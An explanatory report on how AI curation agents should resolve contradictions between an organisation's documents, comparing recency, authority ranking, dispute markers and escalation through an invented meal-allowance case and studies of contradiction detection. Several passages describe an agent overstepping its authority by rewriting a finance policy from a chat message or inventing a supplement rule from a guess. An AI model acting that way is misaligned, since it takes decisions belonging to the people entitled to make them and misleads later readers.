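# How AI curation agents should handle contradictions between an organisation's documents: recency, authority and escalation

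## Curation agents and an example of disagreeing documents

A curation agent is an AI system that can read the documents in a collection and also edit, merge, archive or delete them. Organisations have begun to use such agents to maintain their policies, procedures and internal wikis, a job that staff tend to put off. The agent will eventually find documents that disagree, such as two pages that give different limits for the same expense, or two procedures that prescribe different steps for the same alarm. It can trust the newer document, follow a ranking in which, for example, a policy outranks a wiki page, keep both statements and mark the dispute, or ask a person. These options can give different results on the same files, and whatever the agent writes stays in the collection after it has finished.

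### What a collection holds, and why its copies part company

Formal documents are a small share of what an organisation writes down. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic collection of about 500,000 documents from an invented software company. About 275,000 are Slack messages and 120,000 are emails, while wikis, structured documentation and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating a system) come to about 5,000. These proportions are the designers' model of a company, but people who have worked in one will recognise the imbalance. An expense limit, for example, is set in one official document but may be mentioned in many threads, tickets and meeting transcripts. Sun and colleagues also planted near-duplicates, which differ from the original documents in a few facts, to reproduce the noise of a real collection.

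Copies diverge because changing one doesn't update the others. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts documentation with program code. Compilers and automated tests check code constantly, so mismatches surface quickly. Documentation has no comparable check, and people update it by hand, when they happen to notice a mismatch, and often only in part. A team that copies a figure from a policy into its own wiki creates a second text to maintain, usually without assigning anyone to maintain it.

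The ATLAS experiment at the CERN physics laboratory has a wiki of more than 35,000 pages, written by hundreds of contributors over two decades. Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026) report in *chATLAS* that much of it is outdated, because when contributors leave, there is rarely anyone to revise or retire their pages. When they built an AI assistant for the collaboration, they included only the 4,450 wiki pages modified in the previous five years. They concede that some of the older pages still have value, but identifying those reliably would have required a separate study.

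A well-kept collection has the problem too, because it grows. D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, followed a set of runbooks and related documents at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks. After each incident, software compared the guidance it had given engineers with the steps that had resolved the incident, and suggested gaps to fill. People wrote every change. The collection grew from 57 documents to 78. The study did not count contradictions, but the number of pairs of documents that could disagree rose from 1,596 to 3,003.

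### What a curation agent can change

Many of the AI systems that organisations use with their documents read them without changing them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. Egan and colleagues' system splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds some that match on keywords. It then passes the best passages to the model, which writes an answer and cites its sources.

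A curation agent differs from other agents in its tools. In *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026), the agent that answers questions never receives an editing tool, and the agent that curates never receives the tool for answering. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), only a single curator agent can create, update and delete records in a shared store. Both papers concern stores that AI agents keep for their own use, but the same division applies to a company wiki.

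*ByteRover* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, has only five operations for changing entries: add, update, add or update (whichever applies), merge, and delete. Merging also deletes an entry, because it combines two entries and then removes the source. Every operation includes a field for the reason, which leaves a record for anyone who later wants to know why a page was removed.

Archiving is a milder form of removal, but it can affect readers in much the same way. Microsoft's *Improve your SharePoint site with Copilot in SharePoint* describes a feature that finds pages nobody has viewed or edited for some time and recommends "demoting" them. A demoted page keeps its address and gains a banner about its lack of maintenance, but search and AI agents no longer show it. Similar curation is possible without AI. *Refactoring internal documentation in Notion*, by the engineering blogger lethain,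 describes a script that prunes pages by the date of their last edit, and an archive kept private so that old pages stay out of the search index.

Products also differ in how much they do without being asked. In the SharePoint case a person has to press the button, and a product manager at Microsoft describes running the company's own tool every six months to find pages to retire or refresh. Notion's *knowledge auditor* offers a template that scans procedures every week for duplicates and missing owners. The template never edits anything, so it falls outside the definition of a curation agent. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes one agent that rewrites technical documentation when the code changes and another that audits blog posts and only writes reports. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes software that extracts small units of knowledge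 from policies and procedures and checks each for duplication, overlap or conflict with what the store already holds. Experts review the changes before they are made.

### Karpathy's LLM Wiki

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *LLM Wiki*, a short design note that has become a common starting point for curation agents. Karpathy (2026) objects that under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) the model works everything out afresh for each question, so nothing accumulates. He proposes having the model write and maintain a wiki that sits between the reader and the original documents.

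The design has three layers. The bottom layer contains the raw sources, such as articles, papers and data files, which the model may read but never modify. The layer above is the wiki, a folder of linked text pages that only the model writes. The third layer is a configuration file with the conventions for page layout and the procedures to follow.

Three operations keep it going:

- **Ingest.** A person adds a source. The model reads it, writes a summary page, revises the existing pages that it bears on and adds an entry to a log. One source may touch 10 to 15 pages.
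- **Query.** A person asks a question and the model answers from the wiki, with citations. A good answer can go back into the wiki as a new page.
- **Lint.** The name comes from programmers' tools that check code for faults. Every so often the model goes over the wiki for contradictions between pages, outdated claims, pages that nothing links to and missing cross-references.

Karpathy's note describes two ways of handling disagreement without choosing between them. During ingest, the model records where new data contradicts old claims, which keeps the conflict visible. During lint, it looks for "stale claims that newer sources have superseded", which assumes that the newer source should take precedence. The difference matters little to someone keeping notes on a novel. But Karpathy also suggests the pattern for a business, with Slack threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls as the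 input and "possibly" people reviewing the updates. In that setting, a passing remark in a chat may be newer than the policy it contradicts.

Later adaptations vary in how far they trust the pages. *Beyond Memory* (2026) turns the pattern into a template for group work. Its lint command looks for dead links, stale claims and unlinked pages, but not contradictions. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), which applies the pattern inside a company, treats the wiki as a lossy summary. Only the original sources, and claims that someone can trace to them, count as authoritative, and the generated pages are labelled accordingly. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki of 5,825 knowledge pages with references that let a person or an agent check a claim against the original paragraph.

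The read-only layer is the best safeguard in Karpathy's design, because a mistake on a wiki page leaves the original intact. Many organisations would have to build that layer first. Where staff read a policy on an ordinary intranet page, the agent edits the source itself.

### Why a wrong edit is worse than a wrong answer

Someone who gets a wrong answer may act on it, but the documents stay unchanged and the next person gets a fresh attempt from the same sources. A wrong edit stays on the page, where later readers trust it as much as they trust any official page, and other AI systems fetch it as evidence for their own answers and edits. In the LLM Wiki, a wrong answer becomes a wrong edit once the model files it as a page. Under Karpathy's note, one reader asked how to stop a model's inventions from "slowly becoming the 'ground truth'" over repeated updates.

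*The Wiki That Thinks*, on the blog extendedbrain, describes how that happens. A wiki page wrongly recommends SHA-256 for storing passwords. SHA-256 is a fast scrambling function, which makes it easier for an attacker to try billions of guesses. The model links the authentication page to this page, then uses the authentication page to write one on account security. Soon four pages give the same bad advice and cite one another. Lint finds no contradiction because the pages all agree.

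This case is constructed, but there is some experimental evidence on errors that come back as input. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four language models write short articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one condition the material included the models' own earlier articles, which were replaced with outside texts in the other. By the last round the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when the models' articles returned and in 85 when they did not, a rise of 7.29 percentage points. Open endorsement of the claim fell from 22 articles to 14. The models had come to report the error as something other people say, which still passes it on to the next writer.

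The effect is modest and uneven. One model, Kimi K2.6, accounts for six of the seven extra articles, and false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one in the outside material, so the error was already widespread. Liu's second experiment may matter more for document collections. He blurred the false detail in earlier articles without changing the rest of the text, but the next articles repeated the error about as often as before because the outside material still contained it. Correcting one page probably does little while other copies keep the old figure.

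An agent can also damage a document when it isn't trying to resolve a contradiction. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average. The losses built up, with GPT 5.4 scoring 94.3 out of 100 after two edits and 71.5 after twenty. The four models also tested with a basic set of file-handling tools did slightly worse with them. These figures date from April 2026 and newer models may well do better, but maintainers should worry about how the damage accumulates, since each edit starts from the text that the last one left.

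### The meal allowance

This report compares the four responses using one small, invented case. A company pays travelling staff a daily allowance for meals, and its collection holds four documents on the amount.

| Document | Date | Daily allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Finance policy | Approved March 2023; file last modified February 2026, when someone changed a logo | 60 euros |
| Swiss addendum | June 2024 | 90 |
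| Finance director's chat message | November 2025 | "we are moving to 75 in the new year" |
| Sales wiki page | Edited January 2026 | 75 |

The documents do not show whether the increase to 75 took effect without anyone updating the policy, or whether the sales team acted on an announcement that was never implemented. Suppose that in March 2026 a sales employee is about to spend four days in Lyon, and a curation agent comes across the four documents.

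Under a recency rule, the agent uses the later statement. If it goes by the file date, it picks the policy, which has the later date because of the logo, and arrives at 60 euros. If it goes by the date on which someone wrote the figure, it picks the sales page and arrives at 75 euros.

An authority hierarchy ranks documents by issuer, type or approval, and the agent follows the highest-ranked one. If policy ranks above wiki pages and chat, the answer is 60 euros. This matches the first version of the recency rule by coincidence, since the hierarchy would still give 60 if nobody had changed the logo.

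With a dispute marker, the agent leaves both figures in place and adds a visible note about the conflict to each page, with a link to the other page. The employee learns that the allowance is either 60 or 75 and that the company's documents disagree.

With escalation, the agent sends the conflict and the evidence to a person entitled to decide it, presumably someone in finance. Until that person replies, the employee still finds 60 or 75 depending on which page they open.

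For the four days in Lyon, the two rates give 240 and 300 euros, a small difference, but the agent's edits are harder to put right. If it settles on 75 and changes the policy to match, it has changed a finance rule based on a chat message and a sales page. If it settles on 60 and changes the sales page, it may have overwritten the only up-to-date page. In both cases the policy and the wiki now agree, so the next agent to check them will find no contradiction.

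The Swiss addendum's figure of 90 need not contradict the others, because it applies to Switzerland. An employee in Zurich can be owed 90 while a colleague in Lyon is owed 60. An agent that looks only for different numbers under the same heading will treat the Swiss figure as a third conflicting value and may overwrite it with 60 or 75.

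## When two documents really contradict each other

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both hold for the same subject and scope. The subject here is the daily meal allowance, and the scope is the people, places, products and period a statement applies to. An agent also has to work out what kind of statement it is reading, because a rule and a description can differ without either being wrong. "Travelling staff get 60 euros a day" could be a rule, a description of what finance has been paying, or somebody's plan for next year.

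Most software for finding contradictions relies on a looser test, which comes from natural language inference (NLI). NLI is the task of labelling a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis very likely true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it very likely false, and "neutral" otherwise. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) uses a standard definition from this field, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. Whether two sentences meet this definition depends heavily on context. A model that receives "the allowance is 60 euros" and "the allowance is 90 euros" without the heading of the Swiss addendum is likely to label them a contradiction.

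### Disagreements that are not contradictions

The Swiss addendum and the finance policy have different scopes, but the scopes can overlap. If the addendum covers staff based in Switzerland and the policy covers anyone travelling to France, both apply to a Zurich-based employee who spends four days in Lyon, and they contradict each other for that trip. The agent has to establish whom each figure covers and whether anyone belongs to both groups.

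Suppose the policy also had a footnote that cuts the 60 euros to 45 on days when the hotel provides breakfast. The footnote is a refinement, because it adds a condition to the rule without replacing it. An agent can lose refinements when it merges pages, because a local copy of a policy may repeat the rule and add one useful detail. If the agent treats the 45 euro figure as contradicting the 60 and drops it, the collection may no longer contain the exception.

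The finance director's message of November 2025 did not contradict the policy when the director sent it, because the allowance could be 60 euros until the end of December and 75 from January. In March 2026 the policy still gives 60. Whether the two documents now conflict depends on whether the increase took effect, which neither records.

The policy and the sales page could also use "daily allowance" to mean different things. If finance means meals and the sales team means meals plus local transport, then 60 and 75 are both correct. In that case, somebody should reword one of the pages, because changing either number would introduce an error.

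The sales page might instead describe practice. If finance has been reimbursing 75 euros since January without updating its policy, both documents are correct, because the policy states the rule and the page describes what finance does. Managers would want to know about that gap, and an agent that changes either figure to match the other removes the evidence of it.

One pair of documents still conflicts after all of this. The policy and the sales page, both read as rules about meals, cannot both hold for the same trip to Lyon in March 2026.

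Researchers do not always agree on what counts as a contradiction. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, had a language model plant contradictions in 50 legal and policy documents from an invented aerospace company. They distinguish six types: clashes over dates, numbers, issuing authority and procedure, outright reversals of a policy, and "specificity", where one statement is broader or narrower than the other. In their example of the last type, a rule "applies globally" in one document and "applies only to APAC" (Asia and the Pacific) in another. That is a real contradiction, because both statements are about the scope of the same rule. But their description of the type would also cover the Swiss addendum, and an agent using it would flag every local exception in the company.

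Only one of the 56 contradictions between their documents was a clash of numbers, while 18 concerned dates and 14 concerned specificity, so a checker built around mismatched figures would miss most of them. A language model generated the set, so real companies may well have a different mix.

### Types of conflict and how to respond to them

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements into five types, based on how a model should respond to each. Its focus is web search, where a model answers a question from several pages. The last column below applies the five types to the meal allowance.

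| Type | When it applies | Expected response | Allowance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The sources agree, apart from wording or detail | Answer directly | "60 euros" and "EUR 60 per day" |
| Complementary information | The answers differ, but one person could accept them all | Combine them | 60 for Lyon, 90 for Switzerland |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | The sources argue for incompatible views | Summarise the debate neutrally | Whether 60 euros buys a day's meals in Lyon |
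| Outdated information | The correct answer has changed | Prefer the current answer | 60, if the increase took effect |
| Misinformation | At least one source is probably wrong | Disregard that source | 75, if the increase never took effect |

The last two rows show why these types are difficult to use for company documents. To choose between "outdated" and "misinformation", the agent has to establish whether the increase took effect, which would already resolve the conflict.

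Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries with about nine web pages each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every query independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators had to read the pages at some length. A search for when Toyota "first came" returned extracts with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles show that they refer to different events in the company's history. An agent that compares short extracts from company documents will run into the same problem.

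Gemini 2.5 Flash named the type correctly for 65.3% of the queries, the best result among five language models. When Cattan and colleagues supplied the correct type, models gave the expected kind of response about 24 percentage points more often on average. When the models had to predict the type first, the gain was about 9 points. Contested questions benefited most. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering handled 36.2% of them as expected without the type and 87.9% with the correct one. When it failed without the type, it had usually presented only one side or leaned heavily towards one.

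Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested whether 11 "decision models" could do the sorting more cheaply than a language model. Decision models return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and generate no text. On 406 of the same queries, they were right 50.0% to 67.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% in the same rerun, and ten of the 11 decision models matched or beat it, within the margin of error. A newer language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 70.0%, significantly better than eight of the decision models. It cost $3.65 per thousand queries, compared with 41 cents or less for the decision models.

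Khatri and colleagues had a decision model label every query, then passed the quarter it was least confident about to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the eleven models, the combination was statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. So most of the sorting doesn't need a language model, although the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

For a curation agent, the errors matter more than the price. Even the best system mislabelled three queries in ten, and an agent that mistakes a local exception for outdated information may delete it. The predicted type of contradiction is good enough for deciding what to look at next, but it is a poor basis for an edit.

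Two of their other findings bear on company documents. Removing every publication date, or adding a ranking of the pages by date, made no significant difference to accuracy in any of 22 tests. The models seem to recognise old information from wording such as "former" or "as of", which a policy that simply gives a figure won't contain. Splitting the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether all the answers could be correct, made every decision model worse. The one model they examined closely answered yes to that question almost as readily for contested topics as for complementary information, which is a concern because the definition of a contradiction rests on a similar question.

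False sources were too rare to test properly, with four among the 406 queries, so Khatri and colleagues planted a wrong answer in one page for each of 96 queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the planted answers as misinformation. The decision models caught between 7.3% and 66.7%, and those that caught the most also raised the most false alarms.

### Looking for an explanation that makes both statements true

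Research on conflicting information usually has a model decide which statement to accept and which to discard. Chan and colleagues instead study reconciliation, in which the model looks for an explanation that would make both statements true. In their example, a woman hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues. Some American courts follow a similar principle, the canon of harmonious reading, and interpret the provisions of a statute or contract as compatible wherever they can.

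The experiment uses NLI to score the explanations. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis that appear to contradict each other and writes one sentence to reconcile them. A second model, the judge, then applies two tests:

- **Effectiveness.** The premise and the explanation together must entail the hypothesis.
- **Coherence.** The explanation must not contradict the premise.

An explanation succeeds if it passes both tests. Chan and colleagues took 275 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled, all with "contradiction" as the most common label. On average, 62 of the 100 had chosen it, and no pair was unanimous. One pair consists of "The National Football League semifinals are set" and a statement that the organisers could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people called that a contradiction, but both can be true if the organisers have fixed the dates and promised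 their sponsors to keep them secret for now.

The judge agreed that 195 of the pairs were contradictions, and 13 models tried to reconcile those. Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models exceeded 55%. Most models could avoid contradicting the premise but had more trouble making the hypothesis follow from it. Longer reasoning was associated with less success, with 44% lower odds for each doubling of output length, even after controlling for how contradictory the human annotators had found the pair.

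These scores come from a language model acting as judge. Two of the researchers assessed 104 of the explanations by hand and agreed on 76%. Where they agreed, the model's verdict matched theirs 82% of the time. People evidently differ on what counts as a successful reconciliation, as they do on what counts as a contradiction.

A curation agent could apply the method to the policy and the sales page by proposing that sales staff receive a 15-euro supplement because they eat with clients. This explanation is coherent with the policy and makes the 75 euros follow from the 60, so it would probably pass both tests, but it may be pure invention. Chan and colleagues treat such explanations as hypotheses that still need checking against evidence, and for a company that check is the main part of the job. With a specific proposal, the agent knows what to look for, such as an approval from finance or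 a record of claims paid at 75 euros. If it finds such evidence, the sales page only needs a sentence about who qualifies. Otherwise the contradiction stands, and the agent must not add the supplement to the page, because it would be creating a company rule from a plausible guess.

### Finding the pairs to compare

Comparing every document with every other to find contradictions can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. A collection of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 documents make 49,995,000 pairs, and doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Almost all of these pairs are harmless. If a detector wrongly flags just 0.1% of them, it produces about 50,000 false alarms. If the collection also contains 500 real contradictions and the detector finds them all, only about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

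Detection systems therefore fetch candidates first and apply NLI only to those. Mantravadi and colleagues describe a typical sequence:

1. For each sentence, software finds the five sentences closest to it in meaning, with the same kind of search that RAG uses. It drops any that fall below a set level of similarity.
2. A small NLI model labels each remaining pair. Pairs that it labels contradictory go forward, together with pairs about which it is unsure.
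3. A larger language model, GPT-4o, decides whether both sentences could be true and gives a reason and a confidence level.
4. The software combines the two verdicts. Where they disagree, the more confident model prevails.
5. People check the result.

With five partners for each of 10,000 documents, the detector would compare at most 50,000 pairs, and the same 0.1% error rate would give 50 false alarms. The real number would be higher, because the surviving pairs cover similar matters and are the hardest for detectors to judge. On pairs from different documents, the small NLI model found 66.7% of the contradictions, but only 16.0% of its flags were correct. The combined system found 76.5%, and 66.1% of its flags were correct. Contradictions within a single document were much easier to detect, with scores of 89.5% on both measures.

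About a third of the combined system's cross-document flags were false alarms, and it missed roughly a quarter of the contradictions. It may have missed more, because Mantravadi and colleagues could only count contradictions that they had planted or that one of the detectors had found. Human reviewers noticed a planted contradiction in only 43% of cases.

If the search for candidate pairs misses one, no later step can recover it. To save effort, Mantravadi and colleagues' system also skips numbers, bullet points and sentences of fewer than ten words. "The daily meal allowance is 60 euros" has seven words, so the system would discard it before comparing it with anything. Company wikis consist largely of short lines and lists, so anyone adapting this design for one should change that filter first.

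### How much of Wikipedia contradicts itself

The fullest study of contradictions in a real collection is *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), which examines the English Wikipedia. It counts an atomic fact, meaning a single short statement, as inconsistent if evidence anywhere else in the encyclopedia refutes it under natural language inference (NLI). This is harder than ordinary claim-checking, which can stop at the first supporting source. Here the search has to continue, because another article may contradict the claim.

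Their system, CLAIRE, is an AI agent that alternates between searching and checking. It can look up passages, ask for an explanation of a technical term, and ask for help distinguishing people or events with similar names. After up to ten steps, it scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and shows the evidence to a person. Because it can follow a chain of evidence, it can catch contradictions that a comparison of two passages would miss. For example, one Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. This contradicts two other articles only when they are combined, because one links the sentence to a seal from a particular tomb and the other dates that seal to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century.

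Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts sampled at random from Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024 to estimate how common contradictions are. It flagged 44 facts, of which people confirmed 23 and found the rest, nearly half, to be false alarms. That gives a rate of 3.3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence, or between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the encyclopedia. The estimate is a lower bound because the researchers checked only the facts CLAIRE flagged.

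Contradictions also occur in material built on Wikipedia. AmbigQA is a set of test questions meant to have a single correct answer, but for 4.0% of them, another part of Wikipedia contradicts that answer. A model could fail such a question by relying on the contradicting article.

The same group built WikiCollide, a set of 955 human-labelled facts, to measure how well software performs. They drew the facts from Wikipedia's list of its most important articles and filtered for suspicious ones, so the 34.7% inconsistency rate can't be generalised to Wikipedia as a whole. The external annotators held graduate degrees and spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. At that pace, one person would need about 5,400 hours, or roughly three working years, to check the 50,000 false alarms from the exhaustive comparison.

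Numerical discrepancies account for 54.7% of the contradictions in WikiCollide, and many are differences of a single unit, often a year. One article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while another gives his date of birth as February 1902, which would make him 34. Another 10.6% of the contradictions come from different definitions of the same term. Those would not be contradictions under this report's definition, and a company would need to fix them differently.

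CLAIRE correctly classified 69.3% of the facts in the half of WikiCollide held back for testing. Always answering "consistent" would have scored 59%. CLAIRE's AUROC, the researchers' preferred measure, was 75.1%, which means that given one inconsistent fact and one consistent fact at random, it assigns the inconsistent one the higher score about three times in four. Guessing would give 50%. A much simpler method, one search followed by one verdict, scored 73.0% on the same measure, so the agent's extra steps added little on this test. These results all used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

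CLAIRE raised false alarms when it confused people with the same name, treated rounded figures as different figures, or read a translated title as a second title. It also compared facts from different periods when the extracted sentence had lost its date, and sometimes took one person's belief as a contradiction of another's. In most of these errors, CLAIRE misidentified the subject, the time or the kind of statement. Splitting a text into short facts makes such errors more likely, because the qualifying words may be in the previous sentence. For example, the extract "the allowance is 90 euros" from the Swiss addendum leaves out that the figure applies to Switzerland.

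CLAIRE still helped people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a browser extension based on CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. Some complained about false alarms. One editor said that highlighting doubtful cases was better in theory, but that every mistake was still annoying. The group was small, and the researchers had picked articles they knew to contain several inconsistencies, so the benefit on an ordinary page is unknown. The study supports using a detector to find candidates for people to judge, but the error rates are a reason not to let it edit on its own.

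### What changes with company rules

Semnani and colleagues tested only Wikipedia, not legal or technical documents, so their 3.3% figure can't be used to estimate how much of a company's wiki contradicts itself. Some of their choices would also need to change. Tolerating rounding differences, for example, is sensible when two articles give a city's population as 4.8 million and 5 million, but dangerous when one procedure allows 14 days for an appeal and another allows 15.

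Company documents also leave more of their scope unstated than encyclopedia articles, which usually name the person or place they describe. The finance director's message begins "we are moving to 75", and "we" could mean the whole company, the head office or the finance department. The answer may depend on which chat channel the director posted in, and software that extracts only the sentence loses that information.

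More fundamentally, Wikipedia describes things that exist independently of it. Costa had one date of birth, and an editor can find it in the right records. The allowance for March 2026, however, is whatever someone entitled to set it has decided. If the director announced the increase and nobody approved it, rejected it or formally replaced the policy, there may be no fact for the agent to find. The agent could search every thread in the company and find 50 mentions of 75 euros without learning whether the increase was ever a rule.

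Mantravadi and colleagues illustrate a related distinction with two contract clauses, one requiring 30 days' notice of termination and the other 90. If a statute requires 90 days, a system can resolve the conflict by finding the statute. If no such statute exists, more searching won't help, and the case needs further reasoning or human judgement. They call this second kind of contradiction "retrieval-resistant".

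None of the three NLI labels describes a missing decision. A detector can establish that 60 and 75 are incompatible, and an agent can rule out differences of scope, time and terminology. The agent then has to be able to report that the company may not have decided on a figure, without choosing one itself. If its only options are the two figures, it will set the company's meal allowance by choosing one.

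## Trusting the newest document

Under the recency rule, an agent that finds two conflicting statements follows the later one. The agent needs no knowledge of the company, only the two dates, which almost every file system supplies. People use the same rule every day, for example when they throw away the older of two price lists from one supplier.

Lawyers have long had a version of this rule, *lex posterior derogat legi priori*, which means that a later law overrides an earlier one. If a legislature passes an act that conflicts with an earlier one it hasn't repealed, courts apply the later act, but only the conflicting parts of the earlier act lose force. An agent that archives a whole travel policy because of one newer figure goes further than a court would. The rule also has exceptions. An English court held in 2002 that Parliament cannot repeal certain constitutional statutes by implication,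 and some Canadian statutes prevail over any later act that doesn't expressly override them.

Legislatures normally meet the conditions that make this rule sensible. The same body passed both acts, it had the power to change its earlier decision, and the date of each act is on public record. Company files only sometimes meet these conditions.

### The argument and its three premises

The case for the recency rule can be set out as follows:

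1. The date on a document records when somebody decided on its content.
2. The author of the later document had the power to decide.
3. The later document addresses the same matter as the earlier one.

If all three premises hold, the later document contains the company's most recent decision, and the agent should follow that decision once it takes effect.

The first premise fails because a page's date can change when nobody has made a new decision. Correcting a typo or moving the wiki to new software can give an old page a new date. Some website owners do this on purpose. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trivial edit resets the "last updated" date and that search engines often reward pages that look fresh. A curation agent's own edits can add to the problem. If it inserts a cross-reference into an old page, that page may become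 the newest one on its subject, and the agent may prefer it on the next run for that reason alone.

The best reply is to date the statement instead of the file. Many wikis keep a revision history, so an agent can look for the edit that last changed the figure. This solves the logo problem, but a copied statement can still look newer than it is. If someone in human resources pastes "60 euros" from the finance policy into an onboarding guide in March 2026, the guide now has the newest statement of the allowance, although nobody made a new decision about the amount.

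The second premise fails whenever the later author was only mentioning a rule. Nobody in sales can set the company's meal allowance, however recent their wiki page is. The finance director's message is harder to judge. The director may well have the power to set the allowance, though perhaps not by chat message, and "we are moving to 75" reads more like a plan than a decision.

The newer figure is a reason to look for a decision, and perhaps to doubt the policy until someone has checked. Defenders of the newest-document rule can rightly say that people rarely write down a new figure for no reason. Formal documents often lag behind decisions, so an informal note may be the first sign that a policy has changed. But the note doesn't give the sales team the power to change the allowance, so it doesn't justify editing the policy.

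The Swiss addendum tests the third premise. It dates from June 2024, 15 months after the finance policy was approved. If these were the only two documents, an agent that compared their dates would raise everyone's allowance to 90 euros. The obvious reply is that the agent should check scope first and compare dates only when two statements really contradict each other.

The reverse case, where the general policy is newer than the addendum, is harder. Suppose finance reissues the policy in 2027 with an allowance of 65 euros and no mention of Switzerland. Finance may have meant to abolish the Swiss figure or may have forgotten that the addendum existed, and an agent can't tell which from the dates. Lawyers would probably apply a different maxim here, that specific rules take precedence over general ones.

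### Which date to use

A document can have several dates, and the recency rule gives different answers depending on which date the agent reads. The table applies the rule to the March 2026 trip to Lyon, leaving out the Swiss addendum because it has a different scope.

| Date used | What it records | Newest document | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | When the file came into existence | The director's message, or the sales page if the team created it in January | 75 euros |
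| Modification | When anyone last saved a change to the file | Finance policy (February 2026) | 60 euros |
| Statement | When someone wrote the figure | Sales page (January 2026) | 75 euros |
| Approval | When a person entitled to accept the text did so | Finance policy (March 2023), the only one with a recorded approval | 60 euros |
| Effect | When the rule starts to apply | None; the message mentions "the new year", but nothing confirms it | Unknown |

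A programmer who chooses one of these dates for the agent is also choosing a meal allowance for the company, perhaps without noticing.

The effective date is the one that matters to the employee, and it can be later than all the others. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for software that checks AI agents' actions against policies, separates the date when a legal source becomes available from the date when its provisions apply. Without that distinction, an agent can apply a rule too early. If finance had approved the 75-euro rate in November 2025 with effect from January, an agent that trusted the newest document would have paid the higher rate in December.

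An agent can also apply a new rule to an old case. An employee who travelled in December 2025 and claims expenses in March 2026 would normally expect the December rate, even if the company has since changed it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about statutes as they stood on particular dates. When the models searched the web, they scored about 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on dates after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The gap was not significant when they used a curated collection, which suggests that the web search results caused most of the difficulty. A company would create the same difficulty in its own files if it let an agent delete every superseded version.

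Some records have no usable date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents' memory that first looks for an explicit mark of revocation. It then sorts the dated records from newest to oldest and puts the undated ones after them in their original order, since there is no evidence that they are newer or older. It treats a record with a scheduled expiry date as revoked only once that date has passed. Both precautions would suit a company wiki, where an agent might otherwise take a missing date as a sign of age.

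### How language models respond to dates

Even without an explicit recency rule, an agent may favour newer documents because its language model does. Fang and colleagues looked for this tendency in reranking, the step in which a model sorts search results by relevance. Seven models each sorted 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard test collections. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the front of each passage, without changing its text, and had the models sort the passages again. They dated the last-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage was dated 1926.

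All seven models moved passages with newer dates towards the top of the ranking. The smallest rise in the average year of the top ten was 0.8 years, for Qwen2.5-72B on one collection, and the largest was 4.8 years, for LLaMA3-8B on the other. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally moved passages less, and GPT-4o moved the average passage about two places.

These shifts are small compared with the range of dates. Reversing the list would have raised the average year of the top ten by 90 years. GPT-4o's shift of 1.3 years on one collection is equivalent to one passage moving from 23rd place into the top ten and replacing the one in tenth place.

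In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues had four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) choose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then added the date 1980 to the passage each model had chosen and 2025 to the other. On average, Qwen2.5-72B reversed 8.9% of its choices and LLaMA3-8B reversed 25.2%.

Neither experiment included a control with neutral or reversed dates. The best passages always received the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have counted as a preference for newer passages, even if the extra text had merely disturbed the model. Some of the measured bias may therefore be noise. The models are also old, all from 2024 or earlier.

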